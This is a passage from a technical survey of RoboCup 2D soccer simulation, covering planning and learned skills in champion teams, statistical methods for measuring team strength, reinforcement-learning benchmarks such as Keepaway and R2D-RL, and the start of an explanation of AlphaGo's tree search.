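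Nakashima and colleagues later measured how often plans of one or two passes succeeded, using a team based on agent2D. Against ten opponents, the first pass succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, but both passes of a two-pass plan succeeded only 31% to 44% of the time, partly because teammates didn't know the plan and failed to get into position. Nakashima and colleagues therefore had the other players watch the area around the kicker and run the kicker's search themselves to predict its plan. The players needed no messages to do this because they had the same program and similar enough information. Their predictions matched the real plan about 90% of the time, and the success rate for two passes rose against every opponent, to between 37% and 49%.

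### Planning in layers

WrightEagle, a Chinese team and frequent champion, uses a more general planning method called MAXQ-OP. Bai, Wu and Chen (2015) explain it in *Online Planning for Large Markov Decision Processes with Hierarchical Decomposition*. They describe the state of a match with 136 continuous variables, which makes 10^408 states if each takes a thousand values. No team could work out the best action for every state in advance, but a match has only 6,000 cycles, so a player can plan just for the states it meets.

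The difficulty is that a goal may be thousands of cycles away, much too far for a search that considers one kick or dash at a time. MAXQ-OP divides the task into layers. At the top, the player chooses between attack and defence. Attack breaks down into shooting, passing, dribbling, intercepting the ball and taking up a position. A pass breaks down into kicking the ball to a particular spot, and that breaks down into individual kick commands. The value of a task *i* in state *s* is

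*V*(*i*, *s*) = max over *a* of [*V*(*a*, *s*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*i*, *s*′)]

where *a* is a subtask and P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it ends in state *s*′. In words, the value of passing during an attack is the value of the pass itself plus the expected value of continuing the attack from wherever the pass leaves the ball.

Suppose number 11 has the ball. The program goes through these steps:

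1. It evaluates attack first, and considers defence only if attacking seems impossible.
2. Within attack, it compares shooting, passing and dribbling. For a pass, it looks for promising target spots near each teammate.
3. For each target, it plans the kicks needed to send the ball there. Each kick costs one point, so a quicker pass scores higher.
4. It estimates who would reach the ball first by comparing the ball's travel time with each player's running time.
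5. It continues from the likely outcomes, such as a completed pass or an interception, without simulating the cycles in between.
6. At a set depth it stops and estimates the rest from how fast the ball could advance before an opponent reaches it.
7. It sends the first command of the best plan, and starts again in the next cycle.

The jump in step 5 lets the search look much further ahead in the same time. Bai and colleagues also reduce the work within each layer. A player planning a run to a fixed spot ignores the ball and all other players. The search tries only certain kick powers and angles, improves pass targets in small steps instead of testing them all, and considers only a few target points for shots.

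MAXQ-OP also simplifies the player's problem by treating it as a Markov decision process, which has a single decision-maker that knows the state. Each WrightEagle player therefore takes its world model's estimate as the state and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The team replaces one problem from the hardest class in the complexity results with eleven from the easiest, and accepts that the players' actions may not be perfectly coordinated.

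Bai and colleagues tested the planner by replaying an attack from the 2011 final 100 times against the opponent from that match, HELIOS. An attempt ended with a goal, with the ball driven back into WrightEagle's half, or after 200 cycles. They compared three versions of the team that differed only in how a player chose between passing and dribbling when it had no good shot:

| How the player chose | Goals | Ball driven back | Time ran out |
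|---|---|---|---|
| MAXQ-OP | 28 | 31 | 41 |
| Hand-written rule | 17 | 38 | 45 |
| At random | 15 | 44 | 41 |

The planner's lead over the hand-written rule is a little under two standard errors, so it may partly be luck. The rule was also crude, since the player dribbled if no opponent was within 3 metres and passed otherwise. The test suggests that planning this one choice during play is useful, but it covers a single situation and doesn't show that planning beats a carefully written rule. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of soccer knowledge from its programmers, who have to supply the layers, the estimates and the shortcuts.

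### Skills learned in advance

Some skills are hard to write as rules. The German team Brainstormers had trouble taking the ball from dribbling opponents. Its defenders simply ran at the ball, and failed in almost two-thirds of their attempts. Gabel, Riedmiller and Trost describe in *A Case Study on Improving Defense Behavior in Soccer Simulation 2D* how they replaced this behaviour with NeuroHassle, a skill learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward signal).

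One defender at a time trained against a dribbler from another team's published program. The dribbler started at a random spot up to 3 metres away on the side nearer the defender's goal, or up to 5 metres away on the other side. The defender could choose from 76 versions of the dash and turn commands. It received a large reward for winning the ball, a large penalty if the dribbler escaped or kept the ball, and a small penalty for each cycle. A small neural network learned to estimate how good a situation was from nine numbers, such as the distance to the dribbler and the position of the ball. The defender then chose the action that seemed likely to lead to the best situation.

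After several thousand attempts against WrightEagle's 2006 dribbler, the defender won the ball more than 80% of the time in midfield and failed less than 5% of the time. Gabel and colleagues then tested the skill against several teams in different parts of the field, and it never failed in more than 20% of duels. The other duels included draws, which they recorded when the dribbler kicked the ball away under pressure or neither player had won after 35 cycles. Their team's players started an average of 66 duels per full match. Assuming about half succeeded, Gabel and colleagues estimated that the team would win the ball this way at least 30 times a match.

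Training was easier than a match in several ways. Gabel and colleagues switched off the limits on vision, so the defender always had full information. Its only teammate was a goalkeeper, and the dribbler had nobody to pass to. The skill therefore covers the part of defending where hidden information and teamwork matter least. A team still needs other code to choose which player challenges the dribbler and which players mark the remaining opponents.

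More recently, Zare, Amini and colleagues (2022) applied learning directly to teamwork in *Cyrus2D base*, training a network to predict which teammate the player with the ball would pass to. They collected 1.43 million examples from matches and held back 15% for testing. The network was right on 68.1% of the test examples. A player without the ball uses these predictions to build a tree of up to ten likely future passes. It finds the teammate most likely to pass to it, then looks for an open spot where it could receive that pass. This resembles HELIOS's shared search, except that the player relies on a learned prediction instead of repeating the kicker's calculation.

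The benefit in matches was small. Excluding draws, the team's average win rate against six opponents rose from 48.6% to 49.1%. Its win rate rose from 79.9% to 84.1% against the Gliders team's released code, but fell from 8.6% to 5.8% against the 2021 champion, CYRUS. Even after predicting a pass correctly, the player still has to get free and the pass still has to arrive.

### How much is left to decide during play

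Michael and Obst explain that prepared tactics let players follow a script most of the time and make a real decision only at a few critical points. This is an objection to their own argument that soccer is a harder test than Go, because a winning soccer team might reason less during play than a winning Go program, even if soccer is the more complex game.

The methods above give this objection considerable support. At any moment most players don't have the ball, and they position themselves using a formation drawn by a person. The HELIOS search did no better when it examined more than about 100 positions. Teams also prepare extensively before the match. Prokopenko and Wang estimate that the developers of Gliders, the 2016 champion, ran close to 10 million trials of different versions of the team. The resulting code switched some behaviours on or off according to the opponent's name. Akiyama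 and colleagues noted in their history of the simulation leagues that several other teams had begun to prepare more than one strategy and switch between them to suit the opponent.

But a script can only tell a player what to do once the player has recognised the situation. The player has to estimate where the ball is, judge whether it or a teammate should go for it, and notice when a planned pass is no longer safe. Opponents disrupt most plans of even two passes, so players constantly face these judgements. They may be simple compared with a long calculation in Go, but a player has to repeat them every tenth of a second with uncertain information.

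Michael and Obst point out that the developers of the Go program AlphaGo began by training networks to predict expert moves, so it too started each game with a lot of ready-made knowledge. In soccer, though, people write much of a team's knowledge by hand. Soccer is still a difficult game, but winning at it is weaker evidence that a program is intelligent, because a RoboCup title also reflects the programmers' understanding of soccer.

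Prepared tactics also go out of date. The name-based switches in Gliders don't help against teams its developers have never seen, and Gabel and colleagues advised retraining NeuroHassle before each tournament because opponents change their play.

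## How strength is measured in the RoboCup 2D league

The RoboCup 2D league ranks programs only against each other. There is no human champion at 2D soccer, whereas Deep Blue could play Kasparov and Atari researchers can compare a program's score with a person's. A title therefore shows which team was best that year, but every team in the league could have played badly. RoboCup also aims to beat the human World Cup winners by the middle of the century, but with humanoid robots rather than 2D programs.

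### Games against people

Michael and Obst mention that in RoboCup's early years people with joysticks played experimental games against the programs, and the programs won easily. They give no scores, and they warn that the simulator was not designed for human players, so the controls must have affected the result a great deal. A person takes about two cycles to react to something on a screen, and can't easily use a joystick to order a kick at 83% power, 12 degrees to the left. The people may have lost because of the controls, even if they understood soccer better.

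A test in 2001 avoided this problem because the people only had to watch. Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues recall in *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017) that the organisers changed the simulator without warning so that every player ran at half speed on the upper half of the field. The change was obvious to human spectators, but none of the programs could work out what was wrong. The test is old, and nobody had written the programs to expect such a change, but it shows one way they fell short of people.

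### Chance in a single match

The league decides its title in a single final, and the simulator's random errors can change who wins. Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt, in *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, replayed each final from 2010 to 2015 a hundred times, using the programs that the teams had published:

| Year | Champion | Runner-up | Final score | Champion's wins, draws and losses in 100 replays |
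|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HELIOS | WrightEagle | 2–1 | 19, 14, 67 |
| 2011 | WrightEagle | HELIOS | 3–2 | 76, 12, 12 |
| 2012 | HELIOS | WrightEagle | 4–1 | 40, 24, 36 |
| 2013 | WrightEagle | HELIOS | 2–0 | 55, 23, 22 |
| 2014 | WrightEagle | Gliders | 3–2 | 82, 12, 6 |
| 2015 | WrightEagle | HELIOS | 4–0 | 58, 22, 20 |

HELIOS won the 2010 final against a team that beat it in two-thirds of the replays. Gabel and colleagues conclude that the stronger team won every final after that. The 2012 replays don't really support this, since chance could easily produce a difference of 40 wins to 36, even though the final that year ended in a seemingly decisive 4–1.

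The replays also allow an estimate of how much the goal difference varies between matches. In the 2011 replays, WrightEagle won by an average of 1.81 goals but lost 12% of the time. If goal differences are roughly normally distributed, a loss corresponds to any value below −0.5, which is 2.31 goals below the average. In a normal distribution, 12% of values lie more than 1.175 standard deviations below the average, so the standard deviation is about 2.31 / 1.175, or 2 goals. The 2010 and 2014 finals give similar figures.

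Suppose team A is half a goal per match better than team B. If the goal difference has a standard deviation of 2 goals, A wins 50% of matches, B wins 31%, and 19% are draws. If extra time and penalties split the draws evenly, B wins about 40% of finals.

Poker researchers have statistical methods for removing some of the luck from a result. The RoboCup studies simply play more games. Over *n* games, the standard error of the average goal difference is 2/√*n*. For a half-goal gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, it must be 1.96 standard errors, which takes about 62 games. But with 62 games the measured gap will fall below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the two teams need

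*n* = (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 126 games,

or 21 hours of play at normal speed. A gap of a tenth of a goal would take 25 times as many games, over 3,000.

A tournament can't include that many games, but a good format can reduce the effect of chance. Budden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *RoboCup Simulation Leagues*, played about 1,000 games between each pair of the year's top eight teams and compared the resulting long-run order with the official one. They added up how many places each team was out, and the total was 12 in both 2012 and 2013. Two random orderings of eight teams differ by 21 on average. In 2014 the league adopted a format they had proposed, in which all eight teams play each other once before the final placing matches, and the total fell to 4. One year's result could be luck, so they also simulated 10,000 tournaments in each format by drawing results from the recorded games. The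 new format again came closer to the long-run order.

### The 2016 evaluation

At the 2016 cup, each of the 18 entrants also played one match against the 2015 champion, WrightEagle. Only Gliders and HELIOS, the eventual finalists, beat it. Prokopenko and colleagues then ran about 4,000 games between each pair of the top eight teams, and 1,000 between each of those teams and WrightEagle. For each pair, they rounded the average score to whole goals, then awarded three points for a win and one for a draw.

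| Team | Place in the 2016 cup | Place in the evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gliders | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| HELIOS | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| WrightEagle (2015) | Did not enter | 3 | 18 |
| Oxsy | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| CSU_Yunlu | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Shiraz | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Ri-one | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| FURY | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| MT2016 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

WrightEagle, the previous champion, lost to each of the 2016 finalists by an average of 0.4 goals and beat each of the other six teams by more than two. The top teams had therefore improved by less than half a goal per match in a year, and most of the field was still far behind WrightEagle. Ri-one's third place in the cup was mostly luck.

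The order of the top two teams depends on rounding. HELIOS outscored Gliders by an average of 0.4 to 0.3, which rounds to a 0–0 draw, and Oxsy by 1.2 to 0.5, which rounds to 1–1. Gliders finished first on the goal difference of the rounded scores. Without rounding, HELIOS would have had the better goal difference, by about 15.8 to 15.0. Two of the evaluators, Prokopenko and Wang, had also developed Gliders, though anyone can rerun the games.

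They rounded because averaging the points from every game treats evenly matched pairs differently. Two equal teams that always draw get one point per game each, while two equal teams that never draw average 1.5. High-scoring teams draw less often, so they would gain points just for their style of play. Budden and colleagues had nevertheless averaged the points, because rounding can turn a tiny difference in goals into a large difference in points. The result between HELIOS and Oxsy is a good example of this.

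### Champions of different years

Since old programs still run, researchers can also measure progress by playing teams from different years against each other. Gabel and colleagues took the top four teams from each year from 2010 to 2015 and played each pair of these 24 programs at least 50 times, for a total of more than 17,000 matches. Each year's teams took more points than those of any earlier year. The 2015 teams won about 80% of the points against the 2010 teams, but only 50.3% against the 2014 teams.

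Gabel and colleagues compared these results with an earlier study of the years 2003 to 2007, when progress had been much faster. In that study, the 2003 teams won 8% of their matches against teams from the other years, and the 2007 teams won 72%. In the later study, the figure rose from 21% for the 2010 teams to 57% for the 2015 teams. They attribute the slowdown to the higher standard of play at the start of the second period. But the same figures could come from teams playing almost perfectly or from mediocre teams that had stopped finding ways to improve. Matches against a strong human opponent would help to show which explanation is right.

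The studies cover these two periods because the league kept the simulator nearly unchanged during them. Major changes in 2008, 2009 and 2010 rule out a fair comparison between a 2007 team and a 2015 team. For example, a 2007 team was written before the 2009 limit on stamina recovery, so its players might run out of stamina. Small changes can matter too. In 2011 the organisers halved the time allowed for corner kicks and other restarts, and fixed a fault in the coach language that older teams could exploit. Gabel and colleagues therefore ran every match on a single version of the server.

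The new vision rules of 2023 make comparisons with older teams difficult again. A 2016 team has no code for moving the focus point, so the result of a match between it and the 2025 champion would partly depend on which team was written for the current rules.

Prokopenko and colleagues also played the six champions from 2011 to 2016 against each other, with 1,000 games per pair. The final ranking matched the order of the years exactly, which they take as confirmation of steady progress. The individual results are less tidy:

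- WrightEagle's 2011 team beat its 2013 team by 3.2 to 2.9 on average.
- The 2013 team beat HELIOS's 2012 team by 1.9 to 0.9.
- HELIOS's 2012 team beat WrightEagle's 2011 team by 2.6 to 1.8.

These gaps are too large to be chance over 1,000 games, so the three teams form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. No single strength rating could predict all three results. The cycle doesn't show in the ranking because 3.2 to 2.9 rounds to a draw.

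### A small field with shared code

HELIOS won its eighth title in July 2025, which Okayama University of Science records as a joint award with Osaka Metropolitan University. The team reached every final but one between 2009 and 2025 and won the last four of them, two by 1–0 and one on penalties. A team exactly as good as its opponents would win four finals in a row with probability 1 in 16, so HELIOS's long run of finals is better evidence of its strength than the four wins.

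The league has shrunk from 29 entrants in 1997 and 36 in 1998 to 10 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. RoboCup scheduled the 2026 tournament for 30 June to 6 July in Incheon, South Korea.

The nine entrants are also not all independent attempts at the problem, because most teams build on agent2D. Prokopenko and colleagues name WrightEagle and Oxsy as exceptions. Michael and Obst worry that such a small field lacks variety and that this slows progress. The top places have also become more concentrated in a few institutions. Gabel and colleagues found that the two most successful institutions took 50% of the points won by top-four teams in the first period studied and 68% in the second.

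All this weakens the argument that 2D soccer must be hard because nobody has mastered it. We know a benchmark is hard when many capable groups have tried different methods and failed. Most entrants have been university groups, along with some high schools, and their shared code limits the variety of methods. Sharing code may also leave weaknesses undiscovered, since a team that defends badly against an unusual style of attack may never face that style.

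Unlike a human champion, a published program can play thousands of games without getting tired or changing its style, so anyone can measure a new team against it. Prokopenko and colleagues recommend WrightEagle's 2015 team as a stable standard. The league also uses past teams to decide who may enter. According to RoboCup's *Call for Participation*, each new applicant for 2026 had to submit recordings of matches against two of the top four teams from 2025. Applicants also had to declare any outside code or ideas they had used, which helps show how independent the teams are.

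Budden and colleagues compared each team's long-run rank with its average goal difference against the base code, agent2D. In 2012 the correlation was 0.98, so results against agent2D alone would have ranked the top eight almost perfectly. The correlation fell to 0.55 in 2013 and 0.57 in 2014. Budden and colleagues attribute the drop to teams tuning their play against the published programs of the leading teams instead of agent2D. A big win over agent2D is therefore a poor guide to how a team would do against the best.

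Gabel and colleagues looked for signs that this tuning had gone too far. If new teams were preparing only for recent opponents, older programs should start doing better again as they age. Instead, a typical program lost 10% to 20% of its strength each year. This makes extreme specialisation unlikely, but general progress could be hiding a milder form, because it would also make old programs do worse against new ones.

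Another check is to put players from different teams on the same side without letting them prepare together. Prokopenko and colleagues cite a study of these "drop-in" games in three RoboCup leagues, including 2D. It found that teams that did well in normal matches also tended to do well with unfamiliar teammates, so their strength must come partly from skills that work without a shared plan.

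## Attempts to learn the full 2D match by reinforcement learning

Competition teams use learned skills such as NeuroHassle inside otherwise hand-written programs. A more ambitious goal is to have reinforcement learning produce the whole team, starting from players that act at random. Researchers have worked towards this for more than twenty years, beginning with small parts of the game.

### Keepaway

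In Keepaway, a few players called keepers try to keep the ball inside a small square while opponents called takers chase it. An episode ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the square. *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) mainly studied three keepers against two takers on a square 20 metres wide. A keeper made a learned decision only when it had the ball, and could either hold it or pass to one of its two teammates. Hand-written rules controlled its movement the rest of the time. The reward for each decision was the number of cycles until the next one, so the total for an episode was how long the keepers kept the ball.

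With a complete, noise-free view, the keepers learned to keep the ball for about 15 seconds. With the simulator's usual limited and noisy view, they managed between 9.6 and 11.1 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for random choices. Learning did about as well as a hand-written policy, which reached 9.6 seconds after Stone and colleagues had tried about 30 settings for it. But the keepers did not learn how to cope with limited vision. When a keeper lost track of its teammates, a fixed rule made it hold the ball and look around until it found them.

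### Half Field Offense

Half Field Offense adds a goal for the players to attack. *Half Field Offense in RoboCup Soccer* (Kalyanakrishnan, Liu and Stone, 2007) used a version with four attackers against five defenders, including a goalkeeper, in one half of the field. The attacker with the ball could shoot, dribble or pass to any of its three teammates, who kept to a fixed formation. To focus on learning, the researchers gave players all-round vision and dropped the offside rule.

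In Half Field Offense, the Keepaway method scored in 23% of episodes, compared with less than 1% for random choices, but it learned slowly and its play was visibly flawed. The main reason was *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a result. Keepaway gives a reward for every extra second of possession, so a good pass is rewarded even if a later one fails. In Half Field Offense, nearly all the reward depends on how the attack ends. A goal earned 1 point, while the attackers lost 0.1 points if the goalkeeper caught the ball or it went out of play, and 0.2 if a defender took it.

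Suppose player A passes to B, B exchanges passes with C, and B then shoots. Under the Keepaway method, a player updates its estimates only when it gets the ball back or the episode ends, so A judges its pass by the result of B's shot. With the learning rate of 0.125 used in the study, an estimate of 0.2 for the pass would rise to 0.2 + 0.125 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.30 after a goal, but the estimate for the same pass would fall to 0.2 + 0.125 × (−0.1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.16 after a save. A fourth attacker who never touched the ball would learn nothing from either outcome.

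Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues solved this by having the attackers share their experience. After every action, the player with the ball sent its teammates a record of the situation *s*, the action *a* and the reward *r*. All four attackers then made the same update,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.125 × [*r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

where *Q* is the estimated value of an action in a situation, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action. The value of A's pass now depends on how promising B's next action looks. If B's action has an estimated value of 0.3, the estimate for the pass rises from 0.2 to about 0.21, whether or not the later shot goes in. With this change the attackers scored in 32% of episodes.

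The attackers exchanged these records through a separate training program, not through the narrow channel that players use in a match. This was an early method similar to *centralised training with decentralised execution*, now a common approach to team learning. In this approach, teammates train with information they won't have in a match, such as the full state, but learn policies that need only their own observations. It suits RoboCup because the league restricts what players can exchange during a match but not how developers train them.

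Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues (*Half Field Offense*, 2016) later released a public version of the task and tested attackers that learned to choose among skills from the HELIOS code. Two learners scored against a lone goalkeeper 92% of the time, compared with 81% for the scripted HELIOS attackers. The figures were 63% and 60% for two against two, and 33% and 39% for three against three, so the learners were competitive with the scripted attackers in small groups. But an attacker that chose raw commands at random never scored or even approached the ball, so a learner starting from raw commands would have no successes to learn from.

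### Making the match wait for the learner

R2D-RL, the learning environment that Qin and colleagues released in 2026, extends this work to eleven players a side. It connects the official simulator to standard machine-learning software and makes the match wait for the learner. One cycle of open play goes as follows:

1. Each player's program, a modified version of HELIOS-base, updates its world model and passes its observation to the learning software, with a list of the actions it can currently take.
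2. The learning software waits for all eleven players, then chooses an action for each from that player's own observation.
3. The players send their commands, and the server runs the cycle.

A decision can take longer than the usual tenth of a second and still count for the right cycle, but the extra time was rarely needed. Over 1,000 cycles of eleven-a-side play, the whole process typically took 6 milliseconds, and 99% of cycles took less than 13 milliseconds.

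The policy can control the players through either of two interfaces. The Base interface offers 16 usable actions, most of them HELIOS skills such as intercepting, shooting and three kinds of pass. The policy chooses only the kind of pass, while HELIOS code selects the receiver and the target. The policy can also move a player or dribble in one of four directions. In the Hybrid interface, which is closer to the simulator's commands, the policy chooses whether to turn, dash, kick or catch and sets the angle or power itself.

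Both interfaces block actions that are currently impossible, such as kicking a ball that is out of reach. Whenever HELIOS code finds a good shot, Base also blocks every action except shooting. HELIOS code takes every kick-off, free kick and corner, so even the Hybrid learners don't play the whole match.

The team receives 1 point for a goal and loses 1 for conceding. Because goals are rare, Qin and colleagues added a smaller reward for moving the ball forward. This reward uses a map, built from professional soccer data, that divides the field into 1,600 cells and assigns a value to having the ball in each. The team earns this reward when it takes the ball to a more valuable cell than any it has reached before in that episode. This prevents players from collecting the reward repeatedly by passing back and forth, but a second attack through the same areas doesn't earn it either.

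### Four learning algorithms

Qin and colleagues tested four algorithms. In each of them the players share the same networks, which also receive a number identifying the player.

IPPO and MAPPO are forms of proximal policy optimisation. After the team has played for a while, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, with a limit on how far the policy can change at once. A second network, the critic, is used only in training, to estimate the expected outcome. IPPO's critic receives only what the player observes, whereas MAPPO's receives the true positions of all players.

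QMIX estimates a value for each player's possible actions and combines these into a value for the team. The team value never falls when one player's value rises, so each player can pick its own best action without consulting the others. This restriction prevents QMIX from representing some kinds of coordination, such as when exactly one of two defenders should tackle, because tackling is then good for either defender only if the other does not. Like MAPPO, QMIX uses the full state only during training.

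ParaDQN works with the Hybrid interface. One network outputs the numbers for each command, such as the angle and power of a kick, and another estimates how good each command would be with those numbers. Like IPPO, it learns only from the players' own observations.

### From one attacker to several

Before the full match, Qin and colleagues trained the algorithms on five short attacks near the opponents' goal. The simplest had one attacker and an empty goal, the next added a single opponent, and the other three required several attackers to work together. The table gives the percentage of attacks that ended in a goal with both the forward-movement reward and the action restrictions switched on, averaged over three training runs:

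| Scenario | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX | ParaDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty goal | 94 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| One opponent | 66 | 77 | 61 | 28 |
| A teammate in support | 71 | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Finding a passing lane | 55 | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| Compact defence | 32 | 31 | 49 | 0 |

ParaDQN learned to score reliably on an empty goal, but it almost never scored when it had to coordinate more than one attacker. With several attackers, it had to learn at the same time which commands were useful, what numerical values to give them and how the players should work together.

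Some of these averages combine runs with very different results. QMIX's 29% with a supporting teammate came from one run that scored 86% of the time and two that never scored. A run could build on a successful attack if it happened to find one early, but without that luck it might never learn to score.

The forward-movement reward and the action restrictions mattered most with several attackers. When both were removed, neither IPPO nor MAPPO scored in any of the three team scenarios. With the restrictions alone, MAPPO scored in 0%, 0% and 3% of attacks, and IPPO in 68%, 53% and 8%. Rare rewards can therefore stop an algorithm from learning even when each attack starts near the goal and an attacker already has the ball.

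### Eleven against eleven

In the full match, the learners controlled all eleven players against HELIOS-base. Each episode had 3,000 steps of open play, about half a match. After 30 million training steps, Qin and colleagues tested each of three runs per algorithm over 50 episodes:

| How the players chose | Interface | Average goal difference |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Base | −12.7 |
| MAPPO | Base | −12.8 |
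| Random legal actions | Base | −19.5 |
| QMIX | Base | −22.8 |
| ParaDQN | Hybrid | −26.2 |
| Random legal actions | Hybrid | −31.2 |

Over 150 test episodes, IPPO scored three goals, MAPPO two and the others none. IPPO and MAPPO had mostly learned to concede less often. Two HELIOS-base teams playing each other scored only 465 goals in total over 510 matches of the same length.

The two random teams differ by almost 12 goals, so playing through the Base interface improved results more than training with any of the algorithms did. IPPO and MAPPO improved on random play by less than 7 goals and ParaDQN by 5, while QMIX did worse than random play.

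The players' movements suggest that credit assignment was a major cause. MAPPO conceded about once every 234 steps, and with eleven players acting at each step, the team made roughly 2,600 decisions per goal conceded. Every player received the same penalty, whether it had missed a tackle or was standing at the other end of the field. The reward for moving the ball forward should have helped, but the team received it only when it beat its own best position. This reward made up less than 0.3% of the total size of the rewards that IPPO and MAPPO received in testing.

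The full match therefore resembled the three team attacks when they were run with only the action restrictions, where MAPPO had almost never scored. IPPO had done much better in two of those three attacks, so the lack of intermediate rewards is probably not the whole explanation.

Players away from the ball showed few signs of having learned where to be. IPPO and MAPPO gave similar probabilities to moving in several directions. During training, players picked moves at random with these probabilities, so the moves largely cancelled out and the team roughly kept its shape. During testing, each player always took its most probable action, so a player that gave 26% to moving up the field and slightly less to each other direction would keep going up. QMIX players also drifted in fixed directions, many ParaDQN players stood still or turned on the spot, and goalkeepers did nothing special in their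 penalty area.

Part of the heavy defeat may come from how the players chose actions during testing. But if the team keeps its formation only because its players move at random, it has not learned to position itself.

### What the experiment rules out

Qin and colleagues removed many of the simulator's difficulties. They cut the logarithmic rounding step for distances from 0.1 to one millionth, which leaves only the final rounding to 10 centimetres. They also switched off random errors in ball and player movement, relaxed the stamina rules, gave every player the same physical type and extended the deadlines. The learners still lost heavily, so sensor noise, unpredictable movement and short deadlines cannot explain most of the failure. These difficulties might make learning harder still, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

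The limited view, the eleven players learning together and the rarity of goals all remained, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO gives a little evidence about the effect of the limited view, because only MAPPO's critic saw the full state and the two had almost identical results. But with three runs each and large differences between runs, a real gap of several goals could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also tests only what the critic sees in training, because both teams had a limited view during the match. A better test would let the players see everything during play and check whether the score improved.

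Some of the difficulty also came from how R2D-RL presents information to the learner. When a player's world model had no valid position for someone, the observation contained zeros, with nothing to mark the position as missing. The observation also left out the age of each sighting and the confidence assigned to it, although the HELIOS code tracks both. The learners therefore had less information than a hand-written player.

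### A small training budget

Another explanation is that the learners didn't get enough practice. Thirty million steps make 10,000 episodes, or about 35 days of open play at normal speed, which is far less experience than OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, accumulated in training. Each run on the short team attacks had only 5 million steps, but it included at least 16,000 attacks, all starting close to goal, an area a beginner rarely reaches in a full match against HELIOS-base.

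Qin and colleagues also did not search systematically for good training settings, and they describe their results as initial baselines. For these reasons, the defeats are weak evidence that current methods cannot learn to play the full match.

MAPPO ran at about 155 steps per second with twelve matches in parallel on one processor. At that rate, 30 million steps take just over two days, and a billion would take about 75 days. Longer training might not be enough, since QMIX finished below random play and a team can become too specialised in beating one fixed opponent.

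Work in other simulators suggests that the number of players alone is not a barrier. In *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 vs 11 simulated robotic football*, Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues trained full teams from scratch on a single graphics card, through play against earlier versions of themselves. The players, who could see only what was in front of them, learned to beat several hand-written teams and did better in the full game than players trained two against two.

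However, the opponents were much weaker than HELIOS-base, and the simulator was simpler and faster than RoboCup's, with a ball that bounced off the sidelines. When the researchers moved their method to the RoboCup simulator, the team improved over several days but still did little more than chase the ball. TiZero, a system by Lin, Huang and colleagues, also learned the eleven-a-side game without demonstrations, in Google Research Football.

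*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer* (Taourirte and Mia, December 2025) reports scores that look better, but it tests less of the problem. Taourirte and Mia trained teams of four simulated humanoid robots. Their best method added a layer that plans each robot's path, and it let each robot respond to the average action of its neighbours instead of tracking every teammate separately. It averaged 5.9 goals per match, compared with 4.3 for ordinary proximal policy optimisation.

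But a central server collected what all four robots saw and chose their actions, so the players did not have to coordinate from separate views. Taourirte and Mia don't say how they controlled the opponents, and they report goals scored but not goals conceded. Their best team had the ball 89% of the time, which suggests the opponents were weak. The 5.9 goals therefore can't be compared with the 12.7-goal defeats in R2D-RL.

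The most relevant success is *MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024), which trained players to choose their own actions. They won 66.8% of three-a-side games against a HELIOS team. The games ran in the researchers' own simulator, which recreated the RoboCup rules for moving and kicking. HELIOS may still have been at a disadvantage, since its developers wrote it for eleven players and the official server.

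Li and Bjelonic's team made goals more common early in training by starting on easier fields, with the ball placed to favour the learners. As the players improved, the researchers introduced harder starts, larger teams and stronger past versions of the players as opponents. Games lasted at most 30 seconds, so every decision came shortly before a result. A learned team can therefore beat HELIOS skills when goals come often enough to learn from.

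## Go: search with perfect information and time to think

Training from scratch has not yet produced a good eleven-a-side RoboCup team, but in Go it produced a program stronger than any human within days. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board, which doesn't change while they think.

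In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices for each, compared with 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. Chess programs keep the search manageable by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that scored Go positions well.

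### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, uses neural networks instead of a formula. Its *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, which narrows the search to plausible moves. Its *value network* estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and it learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved copy played the games used to train the value network. The researchers took only one position from each game, because a network trained on whole games had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

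AlphaGo combines the networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It repeats three steps, and each repetition is called a simulation:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves already in the tree until reaching a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Use the networks to estimate the winner there and the probability of each next move.
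3. Add the estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

In step 1, the search picks the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

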